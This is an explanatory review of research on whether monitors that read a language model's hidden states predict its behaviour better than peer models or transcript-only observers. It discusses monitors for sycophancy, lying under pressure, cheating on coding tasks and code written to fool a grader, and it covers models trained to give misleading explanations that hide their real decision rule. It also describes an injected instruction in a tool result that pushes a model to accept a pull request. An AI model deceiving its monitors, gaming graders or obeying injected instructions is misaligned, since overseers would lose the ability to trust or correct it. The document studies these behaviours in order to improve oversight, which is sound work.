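A peer probe reads a different model's hidden states but learns from the target model's labels. Ashuach and colleagues compared peer probes with self-probes, which read the target model's own states. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, each as a target and as a source of hidden states for the other two, and added an embedding model of similar size as another source. The probes read the hidden state at the last token of a question and predicted whether the target model would answer correctly. The questions came from three factual recall datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two mathematics datasets (MATH and GSM1K).

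On the full test sets, self-probes had no general advantage over peer probes. In mathematics, peer probes matched self-probes for every target. In factual recall, only Gemma's self-probe beat the best peer probe, by about 0.02 AUROC. But Gemma's hidden states also usually predicted the other two models best, so its lead may only mean that Gemma represents questions well.

A crossed comparison helps with this ambiguity. Write S(A→B) for the score of a probe that reads model A's states and predicts model B's behaviour. The average own-model advantage for two models is

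D = ½ [S(A→A) + S(B→B) − S(A→B) − S(B→A)].

If A's states are better for predicting every target, that benefit is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The same happens if B's behaviour is easier to predict. When the analysis also included the larger Qwen3-32B as a possible peer, the self-probes' leads on TriviaQA were 0.018 for Gemma, 0.000 for Llama and −0.010 for Qwen 2.5, an average of 0.003. This average slightly understates the self-probes' performance because each was compared with the best of several peers, but it still gives little evidence of an own-model advantage.

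### How agreement between models hides a difference

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that peer probes did well because the models tend to get the same questions right. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so a peer probe can predict the target's success by detecting whether its own model will succeed. To remove this advantage, the researchers scored the probes only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. They still trained the probes on all questions, because a peer probe trained only on the questions used for scoring could have learned to reverse its own model's signal and get every case right.

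As an extreme example of how this affects the scores, suppose two models agree on 80% of cases and a peer probe perfectly tracks whether its own model is correct.

| Predictor | Correct when the models agree | Correct when they disagree | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer probe that tracks its own model perfectly | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Self-probe that is right 70% of the time everywhere | 70% | 70% | 70% |
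| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The self-probe loses to the peer probe by 10 points overall but beats it by 70 on disagreements. It does contain information about the target model, though the overall comparison doesn't show it. But a coin toss, which contains none, also goes from losing by 30 points to winning by 50. The lead on disagreements can be large simply because the peer probe is systematically wrong there. Researchers therefore need to report the self-probe's own score on that subset and the chance score, as well as its lead over the peer probe.

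Chance is a demanding benchmark on disagreements because shared difficulty stops being useful. Take questions with the same visible features, and suppose that the target model answers them correctly with probability t and the peer with probability p, independently of each other. When exactly one of them is right, the odds that it is the target are

t(1 − p) / [p(1 − t)].

If the two models are equally likely to succeed on such questions, each has an even chance of being the one that is right, however hard the questions are. A self-probe that scores clearly above 0.5 AUROC has therefore detected something that distinguishes the target from its peer, but this need not be privileged information. If Llama answers film questions more accurately than Qwen, the topic predicts which of them will be right, and anyone who reads the question can see the topic.

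### What the disagreements revealed

On disagreements, self-probes beat peer probes by a statistically significant margin in all nine pairings of model and factual dataset. They had no advantage in mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of whether they will recall a fact, but not of whether they will solve a maths problem.

They put the factual advantage at about 5%. This appears to be the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the self-probe closes:

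share = (self − peer) / (1 − peer).

If a peer probe scores 0.50, a 5% share is a lead of only 0.025. Dividing the lead by the share gives the peer probe's score. The table shows the results for the three original target models in the analysis that includes Qwen3-32B. The last column is approximate because the published figures are rounded.

| Dataset | Self-probe's lead, all questions | Self-probe's lead, disagreements | Self-probe's own AUROC, disagreements |
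|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | −0.005 to 0.017 | 0.016 to 0.032 | 0.52 to 0.57 |
| TriviaQA | −0.010 to 0.018 | 0.015 to 0.034 | 0.50 to 0.57 |
| HotpotQA | −0.012 to 0.021 | 0.015 to 0.025 | 0.50 to 0.57 |

The self-probes that support the claim of privileged knowledge score between chance (an AUROC of 0.50) and slightly above it (0.57) on the disagreements. With 2,000 disagreements split evenly between the two outcomes, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.013, so 0.57 is about five standard errors above chance. These scores are averages over layers. At the best layer, the self-probes reach roughly 0.53 to 0.59, still far below the 0.75 or so they reach on all questions.

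Ashuach and colleagues consider whether a shift in the kind of question could explain the gap instead. Models tend to disagree on questions near the limit of what they know, and hidden states on such questions might happen to suit self-probes. They argue that a general shift should hurt both probes equally, whereas peer probes got substantially worse and self-probes kept an advantage.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because selecting cases where the models disagree removes exactly those in which a peer probe benefits from its own model's success. Peer probes should therefore fall further even if self-probes have no special advantage. The recovered scores also suggest that both kinds of probe fell by similar amounts. On TriviaQA, Gemma's self-probe drops from about 0.75 to 0.53, and the best peer probe drops from about 0.73 to 0.50.

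The factual gap is close to zero in early layers and becomes reliably positive from about layer 10 or 15, which fits the idea that a model retrieves its own memories as it processes the question. But this trend alone isn't conclusive, because peer probes would also do worse on disagreements in later layers if each peer model's knowledge of its own success built up there.

Timing may explain the contrast with mathematics. The models answered factual questions in at most 32 tokens, but could write up to 2,048 tokens of working for a maths problem. By the end of the question, a model may already have retrieved a fact or failed to, whereas a calculation error would still be hundreds of tokens away. Ashuach and colleagues suggest instead that a problem's structure determines its difficulty, and that any model can detect this structure. Probing later in the working would help to distinguish the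 two explanations.

The consistent sign across nine pairings is decent evidence that a small part of the factual signal is specific to this model, but most of the signal is not. When the target model was given only the names and nouns from each factual question, new probes trained on the resulting states still recovered 54% to 75% of the original probes' performance above chance. The model did not process the full question in those runs, so the probes were probably detecting how familiar it was with the things the question mentioned.

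### The same model in an altered context

In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) built a set of controls from this kind of alteration. They kept the target model fixed and tested how much worse a predictor performs when the hidden states it uses come from a slightly different context.

Oldfield and colleagues' main task used anecdotes from an online forum, in which the author asks whether they were in the wrong. The target model had to answer A or B without written reasoning, and the user added a hint such as "I think the author is in the wrong". They kept the cases in which the model gave the hinted answer, and counted a case as positive if the model had answered differently without the hint.

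The predictor was more powerful than an ordinary probe. It was a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, that switched on only after the target model had answered. With the adapter on, the model could use its stored states for every earlier token to predict, yes or no, whether its answer would have changed without the hint. To check that the predictor could detect something absent from the text, the researchers added a random vector, with a positive or negative sign, to one hidden state. Trained predictors identified the sign.

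They then compared four access regimes:

- **Original:** the exact conversation that produced the answer.
- **Paraphrased:** the same story in new words, written by another language model, followed by the original answer.
- **Serialised:** the original text, word for word, but packed into a single user message with tags to mark who wrote what.
- **System prompted:** the original conversation in its original format, after an added instruction explaining that it was a replay.

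Oldfield and colleagues trained and tested a separate monitor in each regime. Every monitor had to predict the original run's label. The table gives the mean AUROC over five training runs, with two simpler predictors for comparison.

| Predictor | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained self-report | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Logit margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
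| Monitor, paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Monitor, serialised | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor, system prompted | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor, original | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The original monitor had the highest mean for every model, but its lead over the strongest of the three controls was between 0.004 and 0.014. For Gemma 4 12B, the 95% intervals for the original monitor's leads over the serialised and system-prompted monitors included zero. Its lead over the paraphrased monitor was much larger, from 0.067 to 0.102. A paraphrase can change what the model would have answered without the hint, and a monitor given only the paraphrase cannot detect that change.

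These results show that at most a small part of the signal was specific to the run. They don't measure how much was specific to the model, because the serialised monitor still uses the target model's weights and the complete text, and can recompute much of what the original run contained. Oldfield and colleagues included neither a peer model nor a trained text classifier in this comparison, so it doesn't show how well a predictor without the target model's weights could have predicted the same labels.

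"The original run" is distinguished only by its exact sequence of tokens. For convenience, the researchers fed the recorded tokens through the model again instead of saving the states from the first pass. Monitors trained on live states learned almost identically to those trained on the replayed states, as expected with fixed weights.

The cause of the remaining advantage of about 0.01 is unclear, and Oldfield and colleagues don't claim to explain it. The exact states may contain traces of the decision that the model doesn't fully reproduce in another format. The altered formats may also be slightly harder to learn from, since the original monitors were ahead early in training too. Increasing the adapter's rank from 1 to 8 gave it more capacity but left the gap roughly the same for Qwen3-14B.

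### The logit margin as a rival

The logit margin in the table needs no training. Oldfield and colleagues calculated it by subtracting the hinted answer's log-probability from the other answer's in the run with the hint. A model that only weakly prefers the hinted answer would probably have chosen the other one without the hint. The margin came within 0.013 AUROC of the original monitor for Qwen3-32B and within 0.046 for every model.

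Oldfield and colleagues treat the margin as a basic form of privileged information because it comes from the original run, but it is also black-box because it uses only the model's outputs. Comparing the original monitor with the margin therefore tests whether hidden states beat black-box methods. Testing whether the exact context matters requires comparing the original monitor with the serialised monitor instead.

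The margin's strength depended heavily on the task. In a second experiment, a model reviewed a pull request, and the tool that retrieved it also returned an injected instruction to accept it. The task was to predict whether the model would have rejected the pull request without the injection. For Qwen3-14B, the margin scored 0.56 and the original monitor 0.94. For Gemma 4 12B, the margin scored 0.82 and the monitor 0.80, but the interval for the difference (−0.058 to 0.011) includes zero, and this dataset was the smallest. The larger models accepted or rejected nearly everything, so the researchers couldn't test them.

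Even on the forum anecdotes, the margin was unreliable for some cases. Oldfield and colleagues borrowed the idea of disagreement subsets and selected the test cases in which paraphrasing the story changed the label. The model followed the hint under both wordings, so the change must have come from its answer without the hint. These cases made up 13% to 17% of the test set. Every predictor did worse on them than on the remaining cases, and the margin's AUROC fell by as much as 0.275. The original monitor had the highest mean on these cases for all four models, and its lead was often larger than on the full test set.

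A likely reason is that the model was near the boundary between the two answers in these cases, since a change of wording can flip its unhinted answer. A hint would then give it a similar moderate preference whichever side it started on. The margin measures only that preference, while the hidden states may retain more about how the model processed this version of the story.

This subset is fairer to the comparators than the disagreements between models are to peer probes, because the researchers compared only predictors that used the original wording. The paraphrased monitor, if included, would have had the same disadvantage as a peer probe, since its hidden states tend to predict the paraphrase's label, which is always wrong in this subset.

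### A forecast made before the hint

In these experiments, the model has already seen the hint and answered, so the monitor explains a past choice. Oldfield and colleagues also tested forecasting with Qwen3-14B. They gave the monitor the conversation without the hint, in which the model had given an answer other than the hinted one. They then quoted the hint and asked the monitor whether the model would have switched answers if the user had included it.

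The original states gave the best forecasts here too, so their advantage doesn't depend on data from the model's response to the hint. A plausible explanation is that the states reflect how firmly the model held its first answer. The logit margin from the run without the hint measures that firmness directly and has the same cut-off, so it is the natural comparison for this forecast. The evidence comes from one model and one task, and the gap is again small compared with what the altered contexts already achieve.

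### Can a model predict itself better than an outsider can?

A similar dispute concerns models that predict their own behaviour in words. The target model, or a copy with extra training, predicts the target's behaviour, and a different model predicts the same behaviour. As with self-probes and peer probes, the comparison tests whether having the target's own weights helps.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models to answer questions about their own hypothetical behaviour, such as whether their reply to a given prompt would favour a short-term or a long-term option. It compared each model with a second model fine-tuned on records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, and it still predicted itself accurately after the researchers deliberately changed its behaviour. Both predictors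 had learned from the target's behaviour, so a difference in training labels is unlikely to explain the advantage. Ashuach and colleagues point out that the advantage was often limited to simple settings and did not consistently carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that the comparison should also match the amount of computation used. It responds to *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comşa and Shanahan, 2025), which counts an accurate self-report as introspection if the internal state it describes helped cause it. Song and colleagues give a counterexample in which an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature. The person wakes, reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. The fever caused the report, but anyone else could have read the thermometer.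 Song and colleagues propose that a model introspects only if its method is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

One experiment tested whether models can report their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. Four GPT and Gemini models were prompted to write a sentence and then classify their own temperature as high or low. The answer was nearly always "high" after a request for a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, regardless of the real setting. The models were also no more accurate about their own temperature than about another model's.

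The lack of an own-model advantage is only weak evidence that the two predictors have equal access to the answer, because neither did better than guessing. The experiment does show that these self-reports followed the style of the text, which an outsider can also see.

The compute requirement also raises a difficulty for the earlier result. An outsider who can query a model could give it the hypothetical prompt and look at the reply, using about as much compute as asking the model to predict that reply. A strict reading of the definition would then deny the model any privileged access. Song and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and they cite *Looking Inward* as evidence of privileged self-access in larger models with fine-tuning. Matching compute can favor a probe. If the target model is running anyway, reading its hidden states takes almost no extra compute, whereas an observer that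 reruns the model needs a second pass.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises the same concern about experiments whose labels come from the hidden states. In one such experiment, researchers project a model's states onto a direction, sort sentences by the result, and ask the model to predict the category of new sentences from examples in its prompt. Classifiers that read only the input embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to tokens before any layer processes them, predicted the labels as well as the model did. Success at this task therefore may not require the model to know its own states.

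They found the same in an experiment on conflicts between facts a model learned in training and statements in its prompt. The three labels described how strongly the model's states favoured one of the competing facts. For example, with a prompt stating that the capital of France is Rome, a classifier given only the embeddings of "France" and "Rome" matched or beat the model's own predictions.

| Strength to predict | Llama 3 70B, the model's prediction | Llama 3 70B, two embeddings | Gemma 3 27B, the model's prediction | Gemma 3 27B, two embeddings |
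|---|---|---|---|---|
| The remembered fact | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| The claim in the prompt | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

A label computed from hidden states may therefore be just as easy to predict from the text. Singh and colleagues also trained a probe on shuffled labels, which gave a direction with no obvious meaning, and the models could barely predict the labels computed from it. This is consistent with the researchers' view that the models had relied on the meaning of the sentences. However, an arbitrary direction might also be too hard to learn from a few examples, even for a model with some access to its hidden states.

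They accept that *Looking Inward* meets the requirement of privileged access, but they still object that the model may predict its behaviour by simulating its own processing, without representing its internal states as such. That distinction matters for claims about introspection but much less for forecasting a choice, where a simulation that no outsider can match is as good as any other method.

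*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the largest own-model advantage in this dispute. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to act as an "observer", a separate role in which it answers questions about its own behaviour. "Self-monitor" is a clearer name here, because the observer has the same weights as the model it monitors and reads that model's hidden states. The researchers checked the self-monitor's answers against what the model did, and it reached a mean AUROC of 0.907 across five tests that included sycophancy, lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks.

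To test whether the shared weights mattered, the researchers trained two larger outside models on the same data. These scored 0.684 and 0.647, although the appendix lists no score above 0.663 for the better model. The paper takes the gap of more than 0.2 as evidence that access to the model's internals helps.

That gap reflects the weakness of the trained outside models as much as the strength of the self-monitor. GLM-5.3, another outside model, scored 0.828 from the transcript alone, without any of this training, so the self-monitor's lead over the best outside monitor was 0.079. When both could reason before giving a probability, the self-monitor scored 0.823 and GLM-5.3 scored 0.822. The researchers suggest that the change of answer format may have lowered the self-monitor's score, but the comparison shows how much its advantage depends on the way each predictor reports its judgement.

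In one of the paper's tests, each predictor had to use only the user's prompt to choose the best description of the reply that Qwen3.6-27B would write.

| Predictor | Target's own weights | Trained for this kind of task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle (an adapter that answers questions about hidden states) | Yes | Yes | 0.71 |
| Self-monitor | Yes | Yes | 0.63 |
| Target model, asked directly | Yes | No | 0.58 |
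| Target model, given the conversation as quoted text | Yes | No | 0.50 |
| GLM-5.3 | No | No | 0.48 |
| Trained outside model | No | Yes | 0.43 |

The target model lost most of its lead over GLM-5.3 when it had to read the conversation as quoted text, even though its weights and the user's words were the same. This drop is larger than the format effect Oldfield and colleagues found, perhaps because their monitors were trained on each format and could adapt to it. The question also changed from asking the model about itself to asking about an assistant, so format may not explain the whole drop.

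The ranking favours predictors that share the target's weights, and training alone can't explain this, because the trained outside model came last. But no strong outside model was trained on the target's behaviour. The researchers ask whether the self-monitor introspects or has learned a good model of how the assistant behaves, and they mention other work in which models trained to predict their own behaviour had no advantage over other models. Training GLM-5.3 on the same examples would give a much better estimate of what the target's own weights add.

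## Comparing one observer with and without internal readouts

The self-monitor and GLM-5.3 differed in weights, training and access to hidden states, so no single difference explains the gap between their scores. A researcher can remove most such differences by using one predictor twice. A language-model agent first predicts the target model's decisions from the transcript alone. The same agent then predicts the same decisions from the transcript plus a readout, which is the output of an interpretability tool applied to the target model's internals. With T for the transcript and W for the readout, the uplift is

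U = S(agent given T and W) − S(agent given T).

Both runs use the same agent, task instructions and test cases. Any weakness in the agent affects both runs, so a researcher can't produce uplift by comparing a strong probe with a weak observer. Conditional probing, described earlier, has a similar structure, but its predictors learn from labelled cases how to use the hidden state. The agent usually has to work out what a readout means from a prompt, so U depends on how well the agent interprets readouts as well as on the tool.

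The agent may misread the readout, or miss a useful line of the transcript because thousands of tokens of tool output surround it. It may also think for longer when it has more to read, and do better for that reason alone.

### Hidden rules and three kinds of explanation

A tool can also look useful only because nobody asked the target model to explain itself. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder and introduces a benchmark that controls how much the model would reveal if asked.

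Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, each to follow its own randomly drawn decision tree. Each input described a car, a film or a possible policy violation using ten fields, such as a car's price, colour and mileage. The tree used between one and four of these fields to reach a yes or a no. The researchers kept only models that followed their tree more than 95% of the time. A third of the models learned to add a faithful explanation that named the fields behind the answer. Another third learned to add a misleading explanation, citing a different rule that shared no fields with the real one. The rest learned to answer without explaining.

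The agent saw ten inputs with the target model's answers and had to predict the target's answers to 90 others. GPT-5.1 wrote a rule, and GPT-4.1 applied it. Each version of the agent received at most one extra source of information about the ten inputs. To elicit an explanation, the researchers began the target model's reply with its own answer and the word "because", then let it write ten more tokens. The most successful tool, relevance patching (RelP), traces the difference between the "yes" and "no" scores backwards through the network and gives each field a relevance score.

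The table gives accuracy on the 90 inputs, in per cent. The 90% intervals extend about two points either side.

| Added to the ten examples | Faithful explanations | No explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Elicited explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients (how sensitive the answer is to each field) | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
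| Logit lens (hidden states converted directly into token scores) | 72.8 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder (hidden states split into labelled features) | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing (a graph of features leading to the answer) | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

RelP trailed the elicited explanation by 2.4 points when explanations were faithful. It led by 3.3 points when they were absent and by 5.6 when they were misleading. RelP's own accuracy barely moved, while the explanation's accuracy fell by 8.7 points from the faithful condition to the misleading one. The sign of the comparison therefore depended almost entirely on how good the explanation was. (The intervals overlap in the first two conditions, but they are wide partly because some trees are much harder than others, which affects both methods.)

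Giving the agent RelP instead of nothing added 6.4, 4.7 and 3.7 points in the three conditions, so RelP helped even when the model would have explained itself faithfully. But the main experiment never gave the agent both RelP and the explanation, so it doesn't show whether RelP adds anything to a faithful explanation. An automated search for better agents did combine the two, and the result beat RelP alone by one or two points. But the search also rewrote the prompts, and the researchers didn't test the result on models with faithful explanations.

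RelP's lead shrinks further against a black-box program that samples 200,000 decision trees, discards those that don't fit the ten examples and takes a vote among the rest. The program's accuracy was 76.3%, 77.1% and 78.5%, which leaves RelP ahead by 3.1, 2.6 and 0.2 points. The program has an advantage because it considers only trees, and the rule is a tree. Still, some of RelP's uplift may come from helping GPT-5.1 with a search that a better black-box reader could do without RelP.

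With three examples instead of ten, RelP's lead over the agent with no tool grew to about 10 points in the conditions without faithful explanations. RelP helped the agent find the right fields more than it helped it predict answers. Without explanations, it raised the agent's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for naming the fields in the rule from 61.6% to 78.4%. To predict answers, the agent still had to find the thresholds, and a tree with four fields has 15 branching points.

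RelP and plain gradients were the only tools that consistently helped, and neither is a probe. Both send a signal backwards through the weights to measure what affects the answer. The logit lens and the sparse autoencoder, which are closer to probes because they start from hidden states, scored within about a point of using no tool. The automated search also tried probing classifiers and discarded them. Pando is good evidence that access to a model's internals can improve prediction, but it offers little evidence that reading hidden states does.

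### How much a readout can add

Zhong and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the benefit. Let

- D be the ten labelled examples,
- V the target model's elicited explanation,
- W the readout,
- X a new input,
- Y the target model's answer to X, coded as 0 or 1,
- Acc*(D, V) the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach with D, V and X,
- Acc*(D, V, W) the highest accuracy with W as well.

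Then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

I(Y; W | D, V, X) is conditional mutual information, as before, with the readout in place of the hidden state. Its unit in the formula is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

The proof starts from the fact that the best predictor always gives the more likely answer. Adding W changes the probability of "yes", and accuracy can't rise by more than the average size of that change. Pinsker's inequality limits each change to the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. The average of this divergence over all cases is the conditional mutual information. An average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average, which gives the bound.

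For example, suppose the ten cars fit two rules equally well: "yes if the car does at most 32 miles per gallon" and "yes if the car dates from 2009 or earlier". The next car dates from 2005 and does 55 miles per gallon, so the rules disagree. If both are equally likely, no predictor with only the examples can do better than 50%. A readout showing that mileage determines the model's answers identifies the first rule. This one bit of information raises accuracy by 0.5, which is within the bound of 0.59.

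This is consistent with the earlier result that a hidden state adds nothing for an unlimited observer with the complete input. In that result, the hidden state came from the same input X, and the weights were fixed. In Pando, the readout comes from ten other inputs, and the agent doesn't know which rule this model's weights contain. The agent can use the readout to learn about the weights, and through them about the answer to X, but an observer who already knew the weights would gain nothing from it.

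The bound is a poor guide to how much a tool will help in practice. A best-case gain of 4.7 points requires only about 0.006 bits, so even a weak signal could make one possible. The bound also assumes an ideal predictor, which can ignore an unhelpful readout and lose nothing. The real agent lost 2.3 points with circuit tracing when explanations were faithful and 1.7 when they were absent. Distraction is a plausible cause, since the researchers had to cut these traces to about 200,000 tokens even after filtering.

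### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

Pando uses artificial rules that its designers chose. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies the with-and-without design to behaviours that arose in ordinary conversations. Its pipeline, CHIVE, searches for unexpected behaviour and then finds prompt edits that change it. The agent predicts how an edit will affect the target model's choices, a task close to the one in the hint experiments described earlier.

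The researchers ran each target model on 4,714 prompts, mostly from a collection of real chatbot conversations, and sampled 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged unexpected behaviours that occurred in at least 30% of the responses and wrote a yes-or-no question to detect each one. An agent then looked for the cause of the behaviour by editing the prompt. After every edit, the target model wrote 30 new responses, and another language model answered the same question about each one.

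In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). It misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the two parameters a and b, the error appeared in one of 30.

Each edit became a claim that it would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out edits with effects in between. The false claims are plausible, because they come from edits that the investigating agent chose to test. After the researchers removed behaviours with vague causes, effects that didn't recur and edits that changed several things at once, 1,294 claims about Gemma remained.

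The predicting agent read the transcript and gave the probability that a claim was true. In the runs with a tool, it could also make up to five calls to one of three:

- an activation oracle, which answered the agent's questions about a stretch of the transcript that the agent chose;
- a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a description of a hidden state;
- a sparse autoencoder, which lists the most active features in a hidden state with a short text label for each.

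As with the hinted questions, the agent could not edit the prompt and rerun the target model.

These are the AUROCs for claims about Gemma, with three different language models as the predicting agent:

| Available to the agent | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript alone | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
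| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any agent, and two of them significantly hurt Gemini. Karvonen and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls and of token positions for Opus. The paired differences from the transcript-only agent ranged from −0.012 to 0.004, and every 95% interval included zero. (The differences for the main settings don't exactly match those from subtracting the scores in the table.)

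The paper doesn't report the endpoints of these intervals, so we don't know exactly how large a benefit they rule out, but a similar comparison gives a rough idea. When the researchers compared Opus with a specially trained predictor on 1,497 claims about Qwen3-8B, the 95% interval ran from −0.021 to 0.020. Two runs of one agent should agree more closely than two different predictors, so an uplift much above 0.02 is unlikely for Opus.

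The result was the same when the target was Qwen3-8B, including when it reasoned in writing before answering. An overnight automated search for better prompts and settings also produced no uplift.

### Why the readouts did not help

The agent did use the readouts, as each tool changed Opus's yes-or-no verdict on 8% to 16% of claims, depending on the tool and on whether the claim was true. Most changes were to "the edit will have no effect". With the natural-language autoencoder, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the loss and gain roughly cancelled out.

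In one example from an earlier run, a readout misled the agent. A user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video platform, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. The agent concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default wouldn't matter, but changing it eliminated the behaviour. The readout lowered the agent's probability for the true claim from 0.56 to 0.32.

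The readouts usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Karvonen and colleagues had a language model search the autoencoder's descriptions for explicit statements that one caused the other, and it found them for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker clues appeared more often, for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Alone, these clues predicted whether a claim was true with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript-only agent on the same claims. Adding them to that agent's predictions changed its AUROC by only 0.001, which suggests that nearly all of their signal was already in the transcript.

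All three tools had helped in earlier "auditing games", in which researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk and an agent tries to find it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such training leaves the hidden states with an unusual concept that isn't in the prompt, so an agent can find the quirk by looking for concepts that seem out of place. In an ordinary conversation, the cause of the model's behavior is usually a detail of the prompt, which the agent can already see. This explanation fits both sets of results, but the study didn't test it directly.

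### Cases where nobody can check the answer

Several of the study's authors work at Anthropic, which uses tools like these in system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. In a summary on the company's alignment blog, Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons the null result may not apply to that use.

CHIVE's behaviours are mostly simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. System cards examine more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, which may be represented more clearly in the hidden states. They often make claims about what a model believed, for example that it knew its code was hiding misbehaviour, rather than about what it would have done under another prompt. Investigators can also focus on unusually specific or surprising readouts, while CHIVE scores average over all cases.

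Karvonen and colleagues point out that a claim about a model's belief often implies a prediction. For example, if a model bypassed a restriction because it thought this was allowed, the finding is reassuring only if the model would have respected the restriction had it thought otherwise. They recommend treating causal claims based on internal readouts as suggestive until an experiment confirms them. They also note that most case studies in system cards lack a transcript-only comparison. This comparison needs no ground truth if the aim is only to record which conclusions a reader would have reached from the transcript alone.

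### Whether a description adds to the input

Tools that describe a target model's hidden states in words may only restate that model's input. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tests this by giving the describing model, or verbalizer, the original input instead of the hidden states. The verbalizer should then do worse on tasks that need information specific to the target model. For some tasks, the descriptions seemed to add nothing to what the verbalizer could get from the input.

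In some of these experiments, the verbalizer and the target are the same model. The verbalizer can then compute similar hidden states from the text, so the input text alone is a very strong baseline. When the two models differ, the verbalizer has to interpret unfamiliar states, and a poor score might only mean that it failed to do so. The paper concludes that conveying privileged information about an unrelated model needs more work.

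A verbalizer can therefore do well on a benchmark by recovering the prompt from the hidden states, but this ability has no value to an agent that already has the transcript. The input-only verbalizer could also provide a better control for experiments like CHIVE. Researchers could compare a readout with a description of similar length and style that this verbalizer wrote from the text alone, rather than with no readout.

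Karvonen and colleagues ran a related test without a separate tool. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how prompt edits affect each model, using 23,944 training examples for each predictor. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. The self-monitor study lacked this comparison with another model trained equally, though a broader task may need more training data before a model shows an advantage in predicting itself.

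### An uninformative tool or a reader that cannot use it

When uplift is close to zero, researchers can test the tool and the agent separately. To test the tool, they can fit a small classifier to the readouts, add its output to the transcript-only prediction, and check whether held-out predictions improve. To test the agent, they can insert a correct statement of the cause into an otherwise ordinary readout and check whether the agent's score rises.

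| Readout improves a fitted classifier | Inserted statement improves the agent | Likely reason for no uplift |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The tool adds nothing to the transcript |
| Yes | Yes | The agent can use a plain statement but misses the signal in its usual form |
| Yes | No | The agent can't find or use information in readouts of this kind |
| No | No | Unclear until the agent passes its test |

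Zhong and colleagues came close to running both tests. They checked, without involving the agent, whether each tool's scores separated the fields in the rule from the others. RelP had a mean AUROC of 0.90 and plain gradients 0.85, while the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder were at about 0.50. The faithful explanations served as the test of the agent, which gained 8.8 points when it received this useful text. These results suggest that the unhelpful tools lacked a usable signal.

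The evidence about the sparse autoencoder is weaker than that AUROC suggests. The researchers scored it by finding features whose text labels mentioned a field, so poor labels could have hidden a useful feature. The agent also had more help with the gradient tools, because its prompt explained that fields with higher scores were more likely to be in the rule. The paper lists no such advice for the logit lens or the sparse autoencoder.

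The change of 0.001 suggests that the natural-language autoencoder in CHIVE is uninformative. But that analysis used only the clues that a language model had recognised as relevant, and a classifier fitted to the full descriptions might find more. The study also didn't insert correct statements into the readouts. Doing so would show whether the agents could pick out one useful line among many irrelevant ones.

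Gemini's drop from 0.793 to 0.654 must partly reflect how Gemini used the readouts, since an ideal reader could have ignored them. A control with descriptions taken from unrelated conversations would help explain the drop. If Gemini's score fell just as far with those, the cause would be the length or format of the readouts. If it fell much less, the cause would be the content of the real descriptions or how Gemini interpreted them.

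## Measuring the difference and its uncertainty

Many of the probe advantages reported so far are below 0.05. A lucky set of test cases, a leaky split or a search over layers could produce a difference that small, so a researcher needs an interval for Δ as well as an estimate. The measurement has five steps.

1. Group cases that share a source into families, such as versions of one problem or decisions within one episode. Put each family entirely in the training, validation or test set.
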